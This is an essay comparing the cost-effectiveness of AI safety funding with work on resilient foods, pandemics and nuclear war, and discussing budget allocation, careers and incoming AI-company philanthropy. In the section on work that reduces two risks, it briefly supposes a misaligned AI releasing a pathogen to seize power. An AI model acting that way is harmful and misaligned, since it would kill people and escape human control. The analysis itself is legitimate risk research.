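Sandberg's version is the best published illustration of how the next dollar can do more good on a smaller risk than on the largest one. He put the yearly chance of a global loss of industry at 0.09% and the damage at 7% of humanity's potential, an expected loss of about 0.6% of that potential over a century. AI is roughly nine times as large a risk if we use the 5.5% from the food paper. The next dollar still did 20 times as much good on electricity as on AI, because the electricity work had received less than $100,000 in total.

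With logarithmic returns, a twentyfold advantage at $100,000 disappears by the time total spending reaches about $2 million. By the end of the $50 million programme, a dollar would do 20 times as much good on AI safety. Sandberg's numbers support a budget of a couple of million dollars, while the poll's support the full programme and more.

Denkenberger and colleagues drew this distinction themselves in a summary of an earlier draft, writing that AI safety is more important and that "more total money should be spent on it". *New Paper on Artificial Intelligence, Solar Storms and Pandemics*, an announcement from Denkenberger's employer, the University of Alaska Fairbanks, adds that work on electricity catastrophes would generally be more cost-effective now because those catastrophes are so neglected.

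The percentages in the same table are a poor guide for donors because they can favour the option with the lower expected value. In Sandberg's version, the average dollar spent on the programme does more good than AI safety spending in 76% of simulated cases, but only a fifth as much good on average. This is because AI safety spending is usually modestly less effective but occasionally vastly more effective.

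### Estimates from outside ALLFED

Both papers were written by people who work in the field they recommend, so estimates by others are especially useful. Denkenberger pointed to one by Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities. Buhl considered a project costing between $10 million and $100 million to demonstrate that food production could grow quickly after a nuclear war. She estimated very roughly that it would lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points for every $260 million spent. Her 70% range ran from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion, and the analysis took her about 15 to 20 hours.

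We can compare the estimates by converting them into the cost of lowering the risk by one in a million:

| Work | Whose estimate | Cost per one-in-a-million reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Resilient foods, average over $100 million | The 2022 paper's authors (median) | $5,000 |
| Demonstrating rapid food production | Buhl | $2.6 million |
| AI safety at the $3 billion margin | The 2022 paper's authors (median) | $2.5 million |
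| AI safety | Impact List | $1.2 million |

The two AI estimates differ by a factor of two, but the two food estimates differ by a factor of about 500, partly because Buhl assessed a narrower project and counted only existential risk, while the paper also counts partial damage to the future. Even so, if Buhl's food estimate replaces the paper's and the paper's AI estimate is kept, food and AI safety are almost exactly tied. The estimate that gives food a large advantage comes from people who work on food.

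The $5,000 estimate also looks suspicious on its own, because a billion dollars spent at that rate would save a fifth of humanity's entire future potential. In their reply to the evaluators, the authors compared it with a figure they attributed to Open Philanthropy, $200 million for a one-in-a-million reduction from the foundation's last dollar. They said that food was about 10,000 times as cost-effective, although their own median implies 40,000. A gap that wide is much more likely to come from an error in the model than from an extraordinary opportunity that the foundation missed. The paper's estimate for AI safety may also be too optimistic by the same standard, since it is 80 times better than the foundation's last dollar.

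Another outside reviewer, Nuño Sempere, strongly disagreed with ALLFED's estimates but thought the case for having an organisation in the area was relatively solid. Denkenberger himself gave a fair summary under the Impact List post, writing that the peer-reviewed papers put ALLFED ahead of AI safety with high probability, while external analyses were "closer to on par".

#### Impact List

Impact List estimates the cost of saving a life through 28 kinds of giving. Denkenberger quoted its figure for work on existential risk from AI as $137 per life over the next hundred years. This follows from the $1.2 million in the table, because a one-in-a-million chance of saving nearly nine billion people is worth almost 9,000 lives. He compared it with about $170 per life for government policy on feeding people after a nuclear war or volcanic eruption, which he derived from an analysis by the research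 group CEARCH. That analysis rated such policy work as 30 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities. The $137 and $170 estimates are practically identical, given how rough they both are.

The site's creator later had two language models assess ALLFED separately. Their calculation used Buhl's estimate and the assumption that a donation to such an organisation would achieve a third as much per dollar as her project. On those figures, a one-in-a-million reduction costs $7.8 million, and AI safety is 6.5 times as cost-effective. Denkenberger objected that ALLFED has received so little money that its next dollar should do more good than a dollar spent on Buhl's large project. If returns diminish, he is right that it should do more, though nobody has good evidence on how much more.

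Language models also produced most of the site's other estimates, with some review by its creator, who says the quality of the analysis is uneven. The site also doesn't currently distinguish average from marginal effectiveness or account for one donor's money displacing another's, which is a more serious limitation for donors. That is acceptable in a ranking of what philanthropists have already done, but donors can't tell from the $137 figure where to give next.

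#### Counting only people alive today

The food paper also makes a comparison that doesn't depend on the distant future. Assuming an AI catastrophe would kill nine billion people, it estimates that AI safety work saves an expected life for $16 to $12,000. An earlier study by Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce, who also co-wrote the food paper, estimated $0.20 to $400 for resilient foods, even if they helped only in the smaller food shortages. Food does better here partly because this measure counts in full the hundreds of millions of deaths that a shortage could cause without threatening civilisation. Bates's objection about markets applies fully to the food estimate, which rests entirely on the smaller shortages.

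#### Pandemics

Published comparisons are most limited for pandemics, the risk that came closest to AI in the break-even test. Denkenberger and colleagues note that a 2017 study by Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated much lower cost-effectiveness for biosecurity than they themselves did for AI safety and food. But they add that the 2017 estimate was very conservative, so the gap may reflect caution more than a real difference.

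They chose not to model pandemics. They reasoned that if resilient foods beat AI safety, "they could be the highest priority", because people who study existential risk generally give pandemics, climate change and asteroids a lower priority than AI. Their own result shows why this reasoning is mistaken. If neglected food research can beat AI safety despite addressing a smaller risk, neglected pandemic work might beat both.

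## Can each risk be valued separately?

The value of reducing one existential risk depends on how likely people are to survive the others. Avoiding a nuclear war does little for humanity's long-term future if something else ends that future a few years later. The break-even test doesn't account for this, because it treats a one-percentage-point reduction in any existential risk as equally valuable.

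### Surviving every risk

Suppose humanity faces several independent risks, with chances r₁, r₂ and so on up to rₙ, and any one of them would be final. The chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − r₁) · (1 − r₂) · … · (1 − rₙ)

The forum post *What's the best way to allocate resources towards decreasing existential risk?* sets up the problem in this way, with each chance depending on how much people spend to lower it. If they cut the first risk by a small amount x, the chance of survival rises by

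x · (1 − r₂) · … · (1 − rₙ)

The gain from reducing a risk is the size of the cut times the chance of escaping all the other risks, so it doesn't depend on how large the reduced risk was to begin with.

On Ord's estimates, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and climate change is about 87%. The nuclear risk is only a tenth of a percentage point, so it can't be reduced by a whole point. The table therefore uses a reduction of a tenth of a point for each risk, which would eliminate the nuclear risk entirely.

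| Risk cut by 0.1 percentage points | Gain in survival if AI risk is 10% | Gain in survival if AI risk is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.096 points | 0.096 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.090 points | 0.010 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.087 points | 0.010 points |

If the risk from AI is 10%, as Ord estimates, a cut in nuclear risk is worth about 10% less than an equal cut in AI risk. If the AI risk is 90%, the nuclear cut is worth about 90% less, because nine times out of ten the people saved from nuclear war would lose their future to AI anyway.

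These figures compare risk cuts of equal size without accounting for cost. On Ord's estimates, nuclear work is still the better use of money if it can remove a tenth of a percentage point of risk at half the cost of the same cut in AI risk. If AI risk were 90%, the nuclear cut would have to cost less than a tenth as much as the AI cut.

To include this effect in the break-even test, we multiply AI's advantage by the chance of escaping the other risk and divide by the chance of escaping AI. On Ord's estimates, this changes the results only slightly. If we count only philanthropy, the next dollar does 2.7–3.4 times as much good on AI as on nuclear war, up from 2.4–3 times. It still does more good on pandemics than on AI, by a factor of 3.1–3.8 instead of 3.3–4.1.

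For someone who thinks the AI risk is 90%, AI is 27 times as large a risk as pandemics, and the correction raises its lead from 2.2–2.7 times to 21–26 times. However, people that pessimistic often think nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe. If they also believe that doubling the AI budget would reduce AI risk by only a twentieth of the percentage by which doubling the pandemic budget would reduce pandemic risk, most or all of AI's lead disappears.

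#### An experiment on dividing a budget

Most people don't find this multiplication intuitive. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 people to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects to reduce the risk of three independent disasters. Participants knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that likelihood.

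In this set-up, the next dollar should go to the risk where it raises the chance of survival by the largest proportion. This favors risks with a low chance of survival and risks that are cheap to reduce. For example, raising one survival chance from 4% to 9% is better than raising another from 40% to 80%, because the chance of surviving both risks becomes 3.6% (9% of 40%) rather than 3.2% (4% of 80%).

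Participants spread the money too evenly. They rightly favoured the risks that money could reduce most, but gave too little to the risks they were least likely to survive. Rewording the problem to emphasise survival made no significant difference.

The mistake matters less for real budgets than for the hypothetical ones in the experiment. In one sample problem, the three disasters had chances of 98%, 91% and 57%, so the chance of surviving all three was less than one in a thousand. Vasco Grilo, the commenter with the very low estimate of nuclear extinction risk, objected that gains can simply be added when every risk is 10% or less. Elga agreed that the difference is modest when each survival chance is above 90%, and noted that Ord had made a similar point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. In the experiment, every dollar spent on a risk also achieved as much as the one before, which Elga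 and colleagues call unrealistic.

#### When the multiplication doesn't apply

The formula applies to the value of the future that would be lost if a catastrophe ended humanity's prospects. Preventing a pandemic that would kill a billion people in 2030 is worthwhile even if AI kills everyone in 2040, because those people would live ten more years. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today should therefore discount pandemic work by less than the table implies.

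Under the formula, reducing one risk also makes reducing the others more valuable. If work on AI lowered its risk from 90% to 50%, every later cut in nuclear risk would be worth five times as much. Health economists have studied a similar effect with ordinary diseases. *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks* (Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin, 1999) argues that judging a measles vaccination programme only by its effect on measles may seriously underestimate its benefits when other diseases also threaten the same people.

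### Why averting everything can be a mistake

Economists have found almost the opposite pattern for catastrophes that leave survivors. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, showed that it can be a mistake for a society to avert every catastrophe that would be worth the cost of averting on its own, because averting one can make the next less worth averting.

Their simplest example has two catastrophes that will certainly happen at a later date, each of which would halve what people consume. Averting either one costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Welfare in each period is minus one divided by consumption, so a given loss hurts more when people are poorer. (Only the comparison between the totals matters, and a smaller negative number is better.)

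| | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| Avert one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Avert both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Each catastrophe is worth averting on its own, since people would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent it and doing so costs 35%. But the best policy is to avert exactly one. After that, people face a less terrible future and have already given up 35% of their consumption. They would then pay only 33% of what remains to avert the other, which is less than it costs.

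#### The rule

Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule from a model in which catastrophes strike at random and can happen more than once. Let w be the share of consumption that people would give up for ever to avert a catastrophe, and τ the share that averting it would actually take. Let η measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, with η greater than 1. The benefit B and the cost K, measured in welfare, are

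B = (1 − w)^(1−η) − 1 and K = (1 − τ)^(1−η) − 1

Society should choose the set of catastrophes that gives the highest value of

(1 + the sum of the Bs) ÷ (the product of all the (1 + K)s)

The economists summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". If society is already going to avert one catastrophe, with benefit B₁, a second one with benefit B₂ and cost K₂ is worth averting only if B₂/K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the ratio would only have to exceed 1.

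In one of their examples, η is 2 and there are three catastrophes, one large and two smaller. People would give up half of their consumption to avert the large one, and averting it would cost a third of consumption. They would give up 37.5% to avert either of the smaller ones, and averting each would cost 20%. So B is 1 and K is 0.5 for the large catastrophe, while B is 0.6 and K is 0.25 for each smaller one.

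| Catastrophes averted | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 ÷ 1 | 1.00 |
| The large one | 2 ÷ 1.5 | 1.33 |
| The large one and one smaller | 2.6 ÷ 1.875 | 1.39 |
| Both smaller ones | 2.2 ÷ 1.5625 | 1.41 |
| All three | 3.2 ÷ 2.34 | 1.37 |

The best policy is to avert the two smaller catastrophes and not the large one. Averting both takes 36% of consumption, only slightly more than averting the large one alone, and brings a larger total benefit. If society could avert only one catastrophe, the large one would be the right choice. But someone who averted it first and then looked for the next best project would never reach the best combination.

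Martin and Pindyck also tried the rule on seven real dangers, using figures they call rough. Averting each one passed an ordinary cost-benefit test when considered alone. With η at 2, the rule was to avert a deadly virus, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods and storms, but not a climate catastrophe or earthquakes. Raising η to 4 added climate to the list and removed bioterrorism and storms. Nobody can measure η precisely, so a government could justify quite different lists from the same facts.

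#### Does the rule matter to a donor?

Programmes affect one another in this way when together they noticeably change how much a society consumes. In the working-paper version of *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2014) noted that society should avert all three catastrophes in the example if the costs and benefits of averting them were all small enough. Philanthropists' spending on AI safety in 2026 is less than 0.01% of American GDP, so even doubling it would leave society with almost the same income to spend on other dangers.

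The rule also has little effect on the order in which a donor should fund projects. When people can reduce a risk gradually instead of removing it all at once, every risk has to clear the same hurdle. A higher hurdle means society should stop funding sooner, but the project with the greatest benefit per dollar is still the best one. The rule matters much more for a government considering budgets as large as Jones's 15.8% of GDP, because a country can't spend that much on each of several dangers without becoming much poorer.

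#### Does it apply to extinction?

Part of the argument also applies to extinction. Very large programmes draw on the same income, whatever they are meant to prevent, so governments have to judge them together.

The rule depends on there being survivors. In the 2015 model, each catastrophe destroys a fraction of consumption, and people who have already lost a lot suffer more from the next loss. Preventing the first loss therefore makes the second less painful, and so less valuable to prevent. After an extinction, nobody is left to suffer a second loss, so preventing one cause of extinction makes it more valuable to prevent another, as in the survival formula.

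Modeling extinction as a fall in consumption to zero doesn't work either. When η is greater than 1, welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, so avoiding even the smallest chance of extinction would be worth any price. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, instead valued deaths using the amounts people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk of dying. These amounts imply that a life is worth about seven times what a person consumes over a lifetime. With η at 2, a death then counts as heavily as an 88% fall in that person's consumption.

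"Welfare Costs of Catastrophes: Lost Consumption and Lost Lives" finds that the 2015 rule no longer holds once catastrophes kill people, and that an analyst has to work out welfare separately for each combination of policies. Its figures are a poor guide to the value of preventing extinction, because it models pandemics that kill only part of the population, and because people would probably pay far more to avoid certain death than their attitude to small risks suggests.

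### What if advanced AI arrives soon?

Some people who expect very powerful AI within a few years have a more sweeping reason not to value risks separately. They argue that only work on AI matters. If the AI does what people want, it will solve our other problems better than we can. If it doesn't, it may kill everyone, and our work on those problems will have been wasted.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities replied in 2025 that an all-out nuclear war would also make most other work irrelevant, yet hardly anyone thinks people should drop everything else to prevent one. How much value other work loses depends on how probable the disaster is. By the survival formula, work on pandemics or nuclear war keeps 90% of its long-term value if the AI risk is 10%, and 75% if it is 25%. Such work would be useless for this reason only if disaster were nearly certain.

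The optimistic half of the argument needs an account of how AI would solve each problem. Invention is often only the first step. HIV drugs already work extremely well, but the researchers cite an estimate that American political decisions will cause 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030 by removing the money and clinics needed to deliver treatment. An AI-designed vaccine could face the same obstacles.

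AI may also help adversaries. Better technology should mostly help against malaria, because nobody is trying to make it harder to cure. But someone engineering a pandemic can use AI too, and so can both governments in a nuclear stand-off. Optimism about AI is therefore better founded for natural diseases than for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, the two risks that come closest to AI in the break-even test.

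The same optimism would weaken the case for AI safety work, since AI may do much of the safety research too. And if AI will change the world so unpredictably that we should postpone our plans for other causes until its effects are clearer, many current plans for AI policy look doubtful as well. Waiting is also risky, because a field that stops work loses its experts and may not be able to restart when people need it.

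The researchers cite Bertrand Russell, who predicted in 1951 that by the end of the century, barring something quite unforeseeable, human life would end, humanity would return to barbarism after a catastrophic fall in population, or a single government would rule the world. None of these happened. His prediction shows how easily an intelligent person can become convinced that a new technology will determine humanity's future, though one failed prediction about the atomic bomb isn't much evidence about AI.

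#### Useful, but less valuable?

The reply is convincing against the claim that other work is useless. One critic objected that the main argument for working on AI is instead that AI matters far more than everything else, so work on it does more good even if other work keeps all its value. The researchers had left that comparison out, saying it was too big a project to take on there. They doubted that AI work always does more good, but they didn't try to show which work does more good per dollar.

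Another critic suggested, more moderately, that advanced AI cuts the expected value of other work by 50–90%. If pandemic work lost half its value, its uncorrected lead over AI work in the break-even test would shrink from 3.3–4.1 times to 1.7–2.1 times. If it lost 90%, AI work would lead by 2.4–3 times. The two are equal at a loss of about 70–75%, which is well inside the critic's range, so either could come out ahead.

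The researchers resisted using a single discount because AI can also make other work more valuable. Their example was restricting the sale of ingredients for biological weapons. They said these restrictions do only moderate good at present, because a would-be attacker's main difficulty is knowing how to make a weapon. If AI supplies that knowledge, the restrictions become one of the main obstacles left.

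Timing matters in a similar way. Suppose a stockpile of masks would last 20 years, but powerful AI will arrive in five and end the danger from pandemics, for better or worse. If the danger were spread evenly over the 20 years, the stockpile would lose three quarters of its value. But if AI made an engineered pandemic four times as likely during the first five years, the stockpile would keep its full value. A research programme that needed ten years to produce results would be worthless in both cases. A donor who expects advanced AI soon therefore has a strong reason to choose quick pandemic projects over slow ones, and a weaker reason to leave the field.

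### Work that reduces two risks

Some projects reduce several risks at once. Good masks and early detection of new pathogens protect people from a natural outbreak, a terrorist who used AI to design a virus, and an AI that released one to seize power. The estimated value of such work depends on which of these benefits an analyst counts.

Martin and Pindyck deal with this by defining risks according to what a policy can prevent. If one policy would stop both nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism, they treat the two as a single catastrophe and add their frequencies. If the policy would stop only part of each, they add only those parts. The same method works for ordinary grants.

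Suppose a donor can spend $10 million on one of three invented projects:

| Project | Cut in other pandemic risk | Cut in AI risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks and pathogen detectors | 0.006 points | 0.005 points | 0.011 points |
| Vaccine research | 0.007 points | 0 | 0.007 points |
| Safety tests of AI models | 0 | 0.008 points | 0.008 points |

Masks and detectors are the best buy, but a foundation's pandemic and AI teams would both reject them if each counted only one column. The pandemic team would prefer vaccines based on the first column, and the AI team would prefer the safety tests based on the second.

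The choice of heading can also reverse a ranking of causes. If the foundation files masks under pandemics and counts their full benefit there, its best pandemic project scores 0.011 and its best AI project scores 0.008. If it files masks under AI instead, its best AI project scores 0.011 and its best pandemic project scores 0.007. The foundation should buy masks in either case, because the heading doesn't change what the money can do.

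This affects the comparison based on Cotra's estimates, where AI's 12.5-fold lead in size roughly matched its lead in philanthropic funding. Cotra guessed that the biological figure left out cases where a misaligned AI uses a pathogen to take over. If those cases make up 2 of the 25 percentage points of AI risk, pandemic defences could help against 4 points of risk instead of 2, while AI safety work could still help against all 25. AI's lead in size would fall from 12.5 times to 6.25. If doubling either budget would remove the same share of the risk it can affect, the next dollar would do 1.6–2 times as much good on pandemics as on AI.

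The same 2 points can appear on both sides of this comparison because either kind of work could reduce them. Counting them twice would be a mistake only if someone added the two figures to get the total risk. An analyst who credits masks with reducing AI risk also has to credit AI safety work with reducing pandemic risk, because safeguards that stop a model from helping people make weapons lower the risk of an engineered pandemic.

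Indirect effects are harder to count. The wiki entry *compound existential risk* gives the example of climate change increasing international tensions, which set off a race to build AI. The survival formula assumes that the risks are independent, but in this example they are not. If warming added half a percentage point to the AI risk, that would be five times the direct existential risk Ord assigns to climate change, and most of the long-term value of climate work would come from reducing AI risk.

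But nobody has a good estimate of that half point, and an imaginative advocate can link almost any cause to AI. The Rethink Priorities researchers argued that biosecurity, climate work and better international cooperation could help the world cope with AI, but they didn't claim that these were the most effective ways to do so. The case for masks is stronger because the same mask blocks a dangerous virus whether a person or an AI released it. For climate work, a donor would need evidence that less warming would reduce international tensions, that lower tensions would lead governments to build AI more carefully, and that both effects would come before the most dangerous systems arrived.

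## Does the answer differ for a small donor, a large foundation and a job-seeker?

Two donors can agree on the size of every risk, and on how much good the next dollar would do against each, and still be right to spend differently because their budgets differ. Someone with $10,000 should normally give all of it to the best cause, because a gift that small hardly changes how much good the next dollar there would do. A foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars uses up the best opportunities as it spends, so at some point its next dollar would do more good in another cause.

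### Dividing a budget

In an earlier example, AI posed a 10% risk of catastrophe, and doubling the budget for reducing it removed 2% of that risk, or 0.2 percentage points. A second, equally bad catastrophe had a 1% chance, and doubling the budget for preventing it removed 4% of that, or 0.04 points. If the AI budget is $500 million and the other is $50 million, the next dollar does twice as much good on the other risk.

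A $10,000 gift raises the smaller budget by 0.02%, so its last dollar does almost exactly as much good as its first. A donor who split the gift evenly would do a quarter less good than one who gave it all to the smaller risk. A small donor has little reason to split the gift as a precaution, because other people's money already funds work on both risks and one small gift can't noticeably change the balance.

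A foundation with $300 million can change it, and the table shows what three ways of spending that money would achieve if returns are logarithmic.

| How the foundation gives | AI's total budget | Other risk's total budget | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to AI | $800 million | $50 million | 0.136 points |
| All to the other risk | $500 million | $350 million | 0.112 points |
| $208 million to AI, $92 million to the other | $708 million | $142 million | 0.161 points |

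The last row shows the foundation's best split. Its first $50 million goes to the smaller risk, which brings that risk's budget to $100 million. At that point another dollar does equal good on either risk, and from then on the foundation gives AI five dollars for every dollar it gives the smaller risk.

The ratio of five comes from the formula for the next dollar. With a total budget of X, the next dollar removes r·d/(X · ln 2) of the risk, where r and d are the size and tractability at the starting budget. The foundation should keep moving money until this is the same for both causes, which happens when

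X for AI ÷ X for the other risk = (r · d for AI) ÷ (r · d for the other risk)

Each cause's best total budget is therefore proportional to its size times its tractability. Neglectedness isn't in this formula because it only affects how far a cause's current funding is from that total.

In this example, AI should get most of the world's money and more than two thirds of the foundation's, but the next dollar should go to the smaller risk. People who argue about whether AI "deserves more" can easily misunderstand each other when one side means the ideal totals and the other means today's funding gap.

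A donor counts as small if the gift is small compared with that gap. Here, even someone with $10 million should give all of it to the smaller risk. But an adviser whose 10,000 readers each give $10,000 is directing $100 million and has to think like a foundation, because the readers will overshoot the gap if they all follow the same advice.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 budget, for example, includes about $1 billion for AI and at least $150 million for biosecurity. If we use Ord's risk estimates, assume the two risks are equally tractable and count only philanthropic money, pandemic work should receive a quarter of what philanthropists give to the two risks. To reach that share without other donors changing their giving, Coefficient would have to move $260–350 million from AI to biosecurity. It would still give AI about 60% of its money for the two causes, while a small donor with the same beliefs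 would give nothing to AI.

Small donors also have to consider what the foundations will do. If Coefficient would have paid for a project anyway, a donor who pays for it first only frees Coefficient to spend that money on its next choice. A small gift therefore does the most good on projects that the large funders would like to see but can't or won't fund.

### What AI safety work is short of

Money and workers are each more useful when there is more of the other. Suppose a field's output is the square root of its money times its number of workers. If the budget quadruples and nobody new joins, output doubles, the next dollar does half as much good as before, and the next worker does twice as much. Real fields don't follow this formula exactly, but plentiful money generally lowers the value of a donation and raises the value of a skilled person.

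The AI risk field looks like it has a lot of money for the number of people in it. The newsletter The Counterfactual puts that number at "a few thousand". If that means 3,000, philanthropists are committing $500,000 to $630,000 per person this year, although companies and governments pay some of those people.

#### Grant-makers

By the same newsletter's count, only 30 to 60 people worldwide evaluate AI safety grants. Manifund's estimates of staff at 13 funders add up to about 140 full-time posts, but these include operations and communications. By November, the OpenAI Foundation had publicly named three people on its AI resilience team while preparing more than $130 million of grants.

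Julian Hazell, a grant-maker at Coefficient, offers the best evidence that this shortage matters. In a passage The Counterfactual quotes, Hazell says that the technical safety team tripled its staff in a year, roughly tripled its grants, and saw about the same impact per dollar. If returns were logarithmic, tripling the budget should have cut the value of the last dollar to a third. If Hazell is right, good projects had been going unfunded because nobody had time to assess them, and returns didn't diminish over that range of spending. However, the team was judging the impact of its own grants.

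#### Founders and managers

In September 2026 Coefficient launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to start new AI safety organisations. It offers from $200,000 for an early idea to over $200 million for a large organisation. A month later, according to Manifund, Coefficient's careers page listed no open jobs and sent would-be founders to Tailwind. The foundation may now find founders scarcer than grant-makers, or it may just have finished a round of hiring.

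The Counterfactual also criticises the main fellowships for training alignment researchers when the field badly needs operations managers, recruiters, fundraisers and communicators. The first programme for such people planned to take only 15 to 30 in its initial cohort. Cotra nonetheless advises some generalists to leave AI for biosecurity. Both fields can be short of the same people, and Cotra claims that biosecurity loses more without them.

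#### Cash

Some people with small projects are still short of money. Grantmaking.ai, a new programme housed at Manifund, received 581 applications for its first $1 million. Reviewers endorsed 91 of them, and 33 projects received an average of about $30,000. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding them all at the same average would have cost about $1.8 million, roughly a thousandth of this year's philanthropy for AI safety. A small donor could make a real difference here, but a foundation could quickly fill the whole gap if it had someone free to read the applications.

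The Counterfactual, a newsletter, argues that research can't absorb billions of dollars but that media and political campaigns can, because studios, advertisers and campaign staff already exist. It notes that a blockbuster film costs $200–300 million to make and market, and that Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. But a field's ability to spend money is weak evidence that the money will achieve much. The newsletter's own example, the documentary *The AI Doc*, was well reviewed but sold only about 64,000 cinema tickets. The newsletter blames poor distribution and recommends making films for streaming services from the start. That may be right, but it is a guess, and this kind of spending hasn't worked yet.

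### Choosing a job

A job-seeker has to consider personal fit, meaning how good they would be at the work compared with others who might do it. A rough estimate of their value in a field is the good an extra average worker would do there, multiplied by their productivity relative to that average.

Suppose an extra average worker does twice as much good in AI safety as in biosecurity. A microbiologist might be half as productive as the average worker in AI safety and twice as productive in biosecurity. She would then score 1 in AI safety and 2 in biosecurity, so she should choose biosecurity even though AI safety is the better field for most people. A machine-learning engineer with the opposite strengths would score 4 in AI safety and 0.5 in biosecurity. AI and pandemics are within a factor of about four of each other in most versions of the break-even test, so personal fit will often decide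 between them, but it is much less likely to outweigh a hundredfold difference between causes.

A job-seeker's impact also depends on whom the employer would otherwise hire. If the next-best applicant would do the job 80% as well, a job-seeker who takes it adds only the remaining 20%, plus whatever the other applicant does elsewhere. Almost all of the work is additional when nobody else suitable has applied for the post, or when nobody else will found the organisation.

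Biosecurity has some openings of that kind, where the money and the plan exist but nobody has been found to do the work. BlueDot Impact, the training organisation, lists projects it would like somebody to take on with a grant of up to $200,000. Manifund reports that as of November all ten were in biosecurity, with AI projects promised later.

Some people would do more good by earning a high salary and giving part of it away than by working on a risk directly. Stein-Perlman estimates that a strong AI safety researcher can be worth $10 million a year in donations. Even if the true figure is a tenth of that, few people earn enough to donate that much. But the estimate applies only to people who can do research at that level, so an excellent lawyer who would make a mediocre researcher may do more good by donating.

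The value of people and the value of money can also differ only so much, because money can hire people. The Counterfactual suggests recruiting senior researchers from AI companies, where most earn $500,000 to $1 million a year. If a million-dollar salary reliably brought in a good researcher, a donor could always hire one for that salary, and an equally skilled volunteer would be worth no more than the salary saved. The larger gaps can last only where a salary doesn't reliably bring in the right person, as with founders, or managers whose judgement takes years to develop.

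Because jobs and donations depend on different shortages, one person can sensibly work on AI safety and give to pandemic preparedness.

### The money from AI fortunes

Far more money may be on its way. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, estimated in May that the owners of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic would soon have about $370 billion for philanthropy:

| Source | Calculation | Amount |
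|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% of a company worth $850 billion | $220 billion |
| Anthropic's seven founders | 80% of a 13% stake in a company worth $900 billion | $90 billion |
| Anthropic's employees | An outside estimate, adjusted for the company's higher value | $60 billion |

Ransohoff assumed that the owners would want to spend about 10% a year, which comes to $37 billion. If the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, the total would approach $100 billion. These sums cover all causes, including medicine and global poverty.

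In *AI safety philanthropic capital*, PierreChuzeville (2026) models how much money might reach AI safety, narrowly defined, allowing for when donors can sell their shares, how fast they give, and which causes they choose. In the main scenario, funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, then stays level until 2035. Anthropic's founders supply $3.68 billion of the yearly total, or 4.7% of their charitable wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation supplies $3.17 billion, or 1.4% of its own. Funding jumps in 2028 because the model assumes that both can start turning shares into cash that year.

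By the model's estimate, the field could use only $0.92 billion well in 2028, and the money left over would grow to about $20 billion by 2032. The field couldn't absorb the full $6.84 billion a year until 2033.

PierreChuzeville calls this a scenario, not a forecast, and its starting point already looks too low. Philanthropists are likely to commit $1.5–1.9 billion in 2026, several times what the model has for 2027. The model's narrower definition of AI safety explains some of the difference. But if $6.84 billion arrives in 2028, it will be about four times the 2026 total, while the model shows a seventeenfold jump from 2027. The limit of $0.92 billion also looks pessimistic, although some of this year's grants will pay for work over several years.

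#### Will it arrive?

In July, two people with long experience of philanthropy discussed Ransohoff's figures in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* Alexander Berger of Coefficient thought roughly $400 billion in assets and spending of 10% a year were reasonable but very uncertain guesses. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, said wealthy people have tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At that rate, $370 billion would yield $3.7–5.6 billion a year for all causes together, less than the model's estimate for AI safety alone.

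Reich worried most about donor-advised funds, which give donors an immediate tax deduction but never require them to pass the money on to a charity. Berger replied that these funds pay out around 20% a year on average, but Reich objected that an average can hide accounts that sit untouched for a lifetime. Reich also said the estimate might be too low, because donors who believe that AI will bring general abundance within 10 or 20 years should want to spend their money before then.

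Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, which has made the sums larger and the dates clearer. The founders' pledges were worth $112 billion at the offer price of $83, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes an estimate that shares the company and its employees had set aside were worth about another $136 billion at that price. Together, these come to nearly $250 billion from Anthropic alone, compared with $150 billion in Ransohoff's sum.

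Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November 2027 to sell all of theirs. Some money could therefore arrive before the model's 2028 jump, especially since the model's main result excludes employees. But in its filing, the company calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders haven't decided who will receive the money or when.

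### Give to AI now, or to something else?

People can draw opposite conclusions from the same forecast. One is to give to AI safety now, before the new money makes each dollar less valuable. If the value of the next dollar depends on the field's annual budget, it does about four times as much good at this year's $1.7 billion as it would at $6.84 billion.

The argument for haste applies only to spending that later money can't replace, such as training people to use the windfall. Suppose $2 million spent now produces ten good grant-makers, who later direct $30 million a year each. If their judgement makes that money 2% more effective, the gain is worth $6 million a year. The same argument applies to founding organisations that will be ready to grow by 2028. Coefficient seems to accept at least part of this reasoning, since Berger told Asterisk's audience that it wanted to spend faster in response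 to the expected windfall.

Organisations that hire now in the hope of a windfall may never receive it, or could lose it as suddenly as the field lost FTX's support in 2022. A grant that trains someone in skills useful to any employer is therefore safer than one that commits a charity to a large payroll.

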